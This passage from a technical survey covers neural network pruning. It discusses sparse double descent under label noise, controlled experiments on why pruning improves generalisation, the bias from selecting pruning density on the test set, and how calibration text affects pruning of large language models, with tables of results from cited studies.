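He et al. did not see the pattern with correct labels. They suggest that the peak may be too small and narrow to notice in experiments that test few densities. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) cites earlier work that found ordinary double descent on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Even with noisy labels, the dip nearly disappears if each network is judged by its best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Stopping training at the right time would therefore avoid most of the dip. *DSD²* (2023)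 tries to avoid it by training the pruned network with help from a teacher network.

In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) replicated the pattern with 20% label noise, using IMP on networks of many sizes. (This is not the group that introduced compression bounds.) The table shows some of their results.

| Task | Weights before pruning | Weights kept | Test error before | Test error after |
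|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45,200 | 6,061 | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| MNIST | 266,200 | 5,987 | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| MNIST | 8.84 million | 17,094 | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.69 million | 19,647 | 18.7% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.7 million | 57,356 | 13.7% | 12.9% |

Pruning helped most where the full network was overfitting badly, and it slightly hurt the largest MNIST network. The best pruned networks did not fit all the training labels.

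Arora and colleagues call the number of weights kept the "effective number of parameters", because it varies much less than the size of the original network. This number doesn't include the information needed to describe the mask. From the smallest to the largest MNIST network, the number of kept weights grows 2.8-fold, while the number of bits needed to describe the mask grows sevenfold, from 25,700 to 179,000. Tickets with similar numbers of kept weights can therefore have very different counting bounds.

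*SAFE* (2025) found the same pattern with another pruning method, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise. Accuracy fell as sparsity increased to 80%, rose sharply to 79% at 90% sparsity, and fell to 77% at 95%. The paper's own method, which also optimises for flat minima, was 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate across noise levels and sparsities, so sparsity alone is a poor remedy for wrong labels.

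In theory, a sparse network can overfit completely. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) show in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* that pruning before training improves their generalisation bound if the fraction removed stays below a threshold. They also show that at some larger fraction, training still drives the loss towards zero by memorising noise, but the network predicts no better than chance. In the collapsed phase of He and colleagues, by contrast, training accuracy fell too, so those networks were failing to learn rather than memorising.

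### Fewer weights, longer training or added noise?

Pruning could improve generalisation because it leaves fewer weights, because each round adds training, or because removing weights disturbs the network in a useful way. Jin and colleagues tested the first explanation by training narrower dense networks for the normal time. They tested the second by training the full network for as long as pruning would take, with the same repeated learning-rate schedule, but without removing any weights. They also pruned at random. In the pruned networks shown here, the surviving weights kept their trained values after each round, and only the learning-rate schedule restarted. The table gives test errors in per cent.

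| Network and task | Wrong labels | Full network | Pruned by magnitude | Pruned at random | Full, longer training | Narrower network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 15% | 13.4 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 8.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 40.3 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 39.9 | 25.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
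| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 62.7 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 59.5 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 30.3 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 61.0 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 60.6 | 57.9 |

With correct labels, longer training accounts for all of the improvement in these rows, and narrowing the network mostly does not help. With many wrong labels, longer training barely helps, while narrower networks do nearly as well as pruned ones, or better. So the number of weights matters mainly when the network has wrong labels to memorise.

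Random pruning had a lower error than magnitude pruning in 9 of the 13 experiments with wrong labels, so protection against label noise does not require a mask chosen from the data. A random mask also adds nothing to a generalisation bound. With correct labels, however, random pruning did slightly worse than magnitude pruning on all five networks.

Jin and colleagues also found that resetting the weights reduced error. With 15% of the labels wrong, LeNet's error was 4.4% when they rewound the surviving weights after each round, as in ordinary IMP, and 10.0% when they kept the trained values. The trained values had probably already fitted some of the wrong labels.

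Another control supports the view that pruned networks do better because they do not fit wrong labels. Jin and colleagues removed from the training set every image that a pruned network misclassified, then trained a full network on the rest. With 60% wrong labels, a VGG-16 trained this way had a test error of 17.8%, lower than pruning itself achieved.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the third explanation on correctly labelled data. They removed whole filters during training and measured instability, the share of test accuracy lost immediately after each removal. For the same number of weights removed, less stable pruning led to better final accuracy. The correlation between stability and accuracy was −0.73 for VGG-11 and −0.43 for ResNet-18. Removing the largest filters, which does the most immediate damage, could work better than removing the smallest.

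They then set the same filters to zero for only 50 training steps and let them grow back. Final accuracy was about the same as with permanent removal, so the improvement did not depend on having fewer weights. Adding random noise to the weights for 1,105 steps also helped. But the benefit disappears if pruning is too disruptive. It is also tiny under standard training, where the best pruned ResNet-18 reached 94.41% and the unpruned one 94.35%.

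Restoring pruned weights has the opposite effect when labels are noisy. He and colleagues took networks in the sweet phase, restored the pruned weights with initial values of zero and continued training at a low learning rate, and the networks soon overfitted severely. The weights therefore have to stay removed when labels are noisy, even though a temporary disturbance or longer training can be enough with correct labels.

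He et al. reject flat minima as an explanation of sparse double descent, partly because of this experiment. They instead propose the distance between initial and final weights, which Sakamoto and Sato also found important for IMP. This distance peaks where test accuracy is worst on MNIST, but the match is weaker on CIFAR.

### Choosing the density on the test set

Someone who prunes a network to 20 densities and reports the lowest test error has used the test set to choose a network. Arora and colleagues do this by definition, since their "best pruned model" is the one with the lowest test error. The best-of-N formula limits the resulting bias. With N = 20 densities and n = 10,000 test images, the reported error is too low by at most

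√( ln 20 / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.012

on average, or 1.2 percentage points.

The real bias is usually smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. If all 20 networks have a true error of 8%, each measured error has a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent measurements is then on average 0.5 points, or 1.87 standard deviations, below the true value. Networks at neighbouring densities also make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias further.

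This bias cannot explain a fall from 16.3% to 7.1%, but it could explain many of the improvements reported for correct labels, which are often half a percentage point or less. Jin and colleagues avoid it by choosing the density on validation images and using the test set only afterwards.

The bias is small because the test images are used only to choose one of 20 densities, which takes 4.3 bits, or 3.0 nats. IMP has already used the training set to decide which weights to keep at each density. If someone instead used the test images to choose among all LeNet masks at 3.6% density, the choice could take 59,500 bits, or 41,200 nats. The same formula would then allow a bias of 144 percentage points, so the test error would no longer guarantee anything about the error on new images.

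If researchers also adjust the pruning method after seeing test results, N has to count every network they might have ended up with, as with Russo and Zou's analyst Bob. *QK-Wanda* (2026), which presents a method for pruning language models, acknowledges a mild form of this problem. It also used its evaluation texts to compare calibration settings, and it reserved no separate texts for development.

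### Language models and small calibration sets

Engineers often use a small sample of text, called a calibration set, to prune trained large language models without retraining them. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a common choice, in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. At 17 bits per token, this text contains at most about 4.5 million bits. A mask that keeps 40% of 7 billion weights takes 6.8 billion bits to describe, so it could in principle store the calibration set many times over.

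The particular sample used for pruning seems to matter little. *SparseGPT* (2023) pruned a model to 50% sparsity five times with different random samples. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged 13.52 with a standard deviation of 0.075. This alone does not rule out overfitting, because every sample could cause the same amount. Larger samples soon stopped helping, which is better evidence against overfitting. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) likewise found no benefit beyond 256 samples when it adjusted the remaining weights one matrix at a time.

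Fitting the remaining weights too closely to the sample can still cause overfitting. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) found that matching the original model's outputs more closely on the calibration text does not always improve the pruned model on other data. Calibrating on text the model itself generated reduced the problem.

The source of the calibration text matters far more than which sample is drawn from it. Xu and colleagues compared C4, a web-text dataset commonly used as the default, with an equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and mathematics texts. They pruned two models to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT and Wanda. SparseGPT uses the calibration text to choose the mask and adjust the remaining weights. Wanda uses it only to choose the mask, so any difference between its results on the same model comes from the mask. The table gives the percentage of the original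 model's performance that remained after pruning.

| Model and method | Code, C4 | Code, mixture | Overall, C4 | Overall, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda | 1.3 | 14.7 | 34.0 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 0.4 | 52.3 | 40.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 8.7 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 6.3 | 62.9 | 50.1 | 74.0 |

For Qwen, changing only the mask raised the retained coding performance from 8.7% to 46.1%. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, kept only 9.5% of LLaMA's overall performance and 14.5% of Qwen's. The mixture's advantage also held on benchmarks that were not used to build it. With SparseGPT, LLaMA kept 64.4% of its performance on these benchmarks after calibration on the mixture, compared with 44.4% after calibration on C4.

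A generalisation bound computed on the calibration set covers only new text from the same source, so it does not measure these losses, and they are not overfitting in the sense of the bound. For example, a mask chosen on web text may work well on other web text and still remove weights needed for code.

Other studies find that the effect of the calibration text depends on the task and the pruning method. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), calibrating on mathematical reasoning rather than ordinary pretraining text preserved more mathematical ability but lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, by 2.2 points. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that sentiment classification was sensitive to the calibration text, but judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was not. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), the choice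 of text strongly affected one structured pruning method, SliceGPT, but had little effect on another, ShortGPT.

Average scores can hide the effect of the data used to choose the mask. For *GRASPrune* (2026), another structured method, average accuracy ranged only from 59.4% to 62.1% across different texts used to learn which parts to keep. For LLaMA at 60% sparsity, Xu and colleagues found that commonsense accuracy varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration sets, but the share of coding performance retained varied by 51.9 points.
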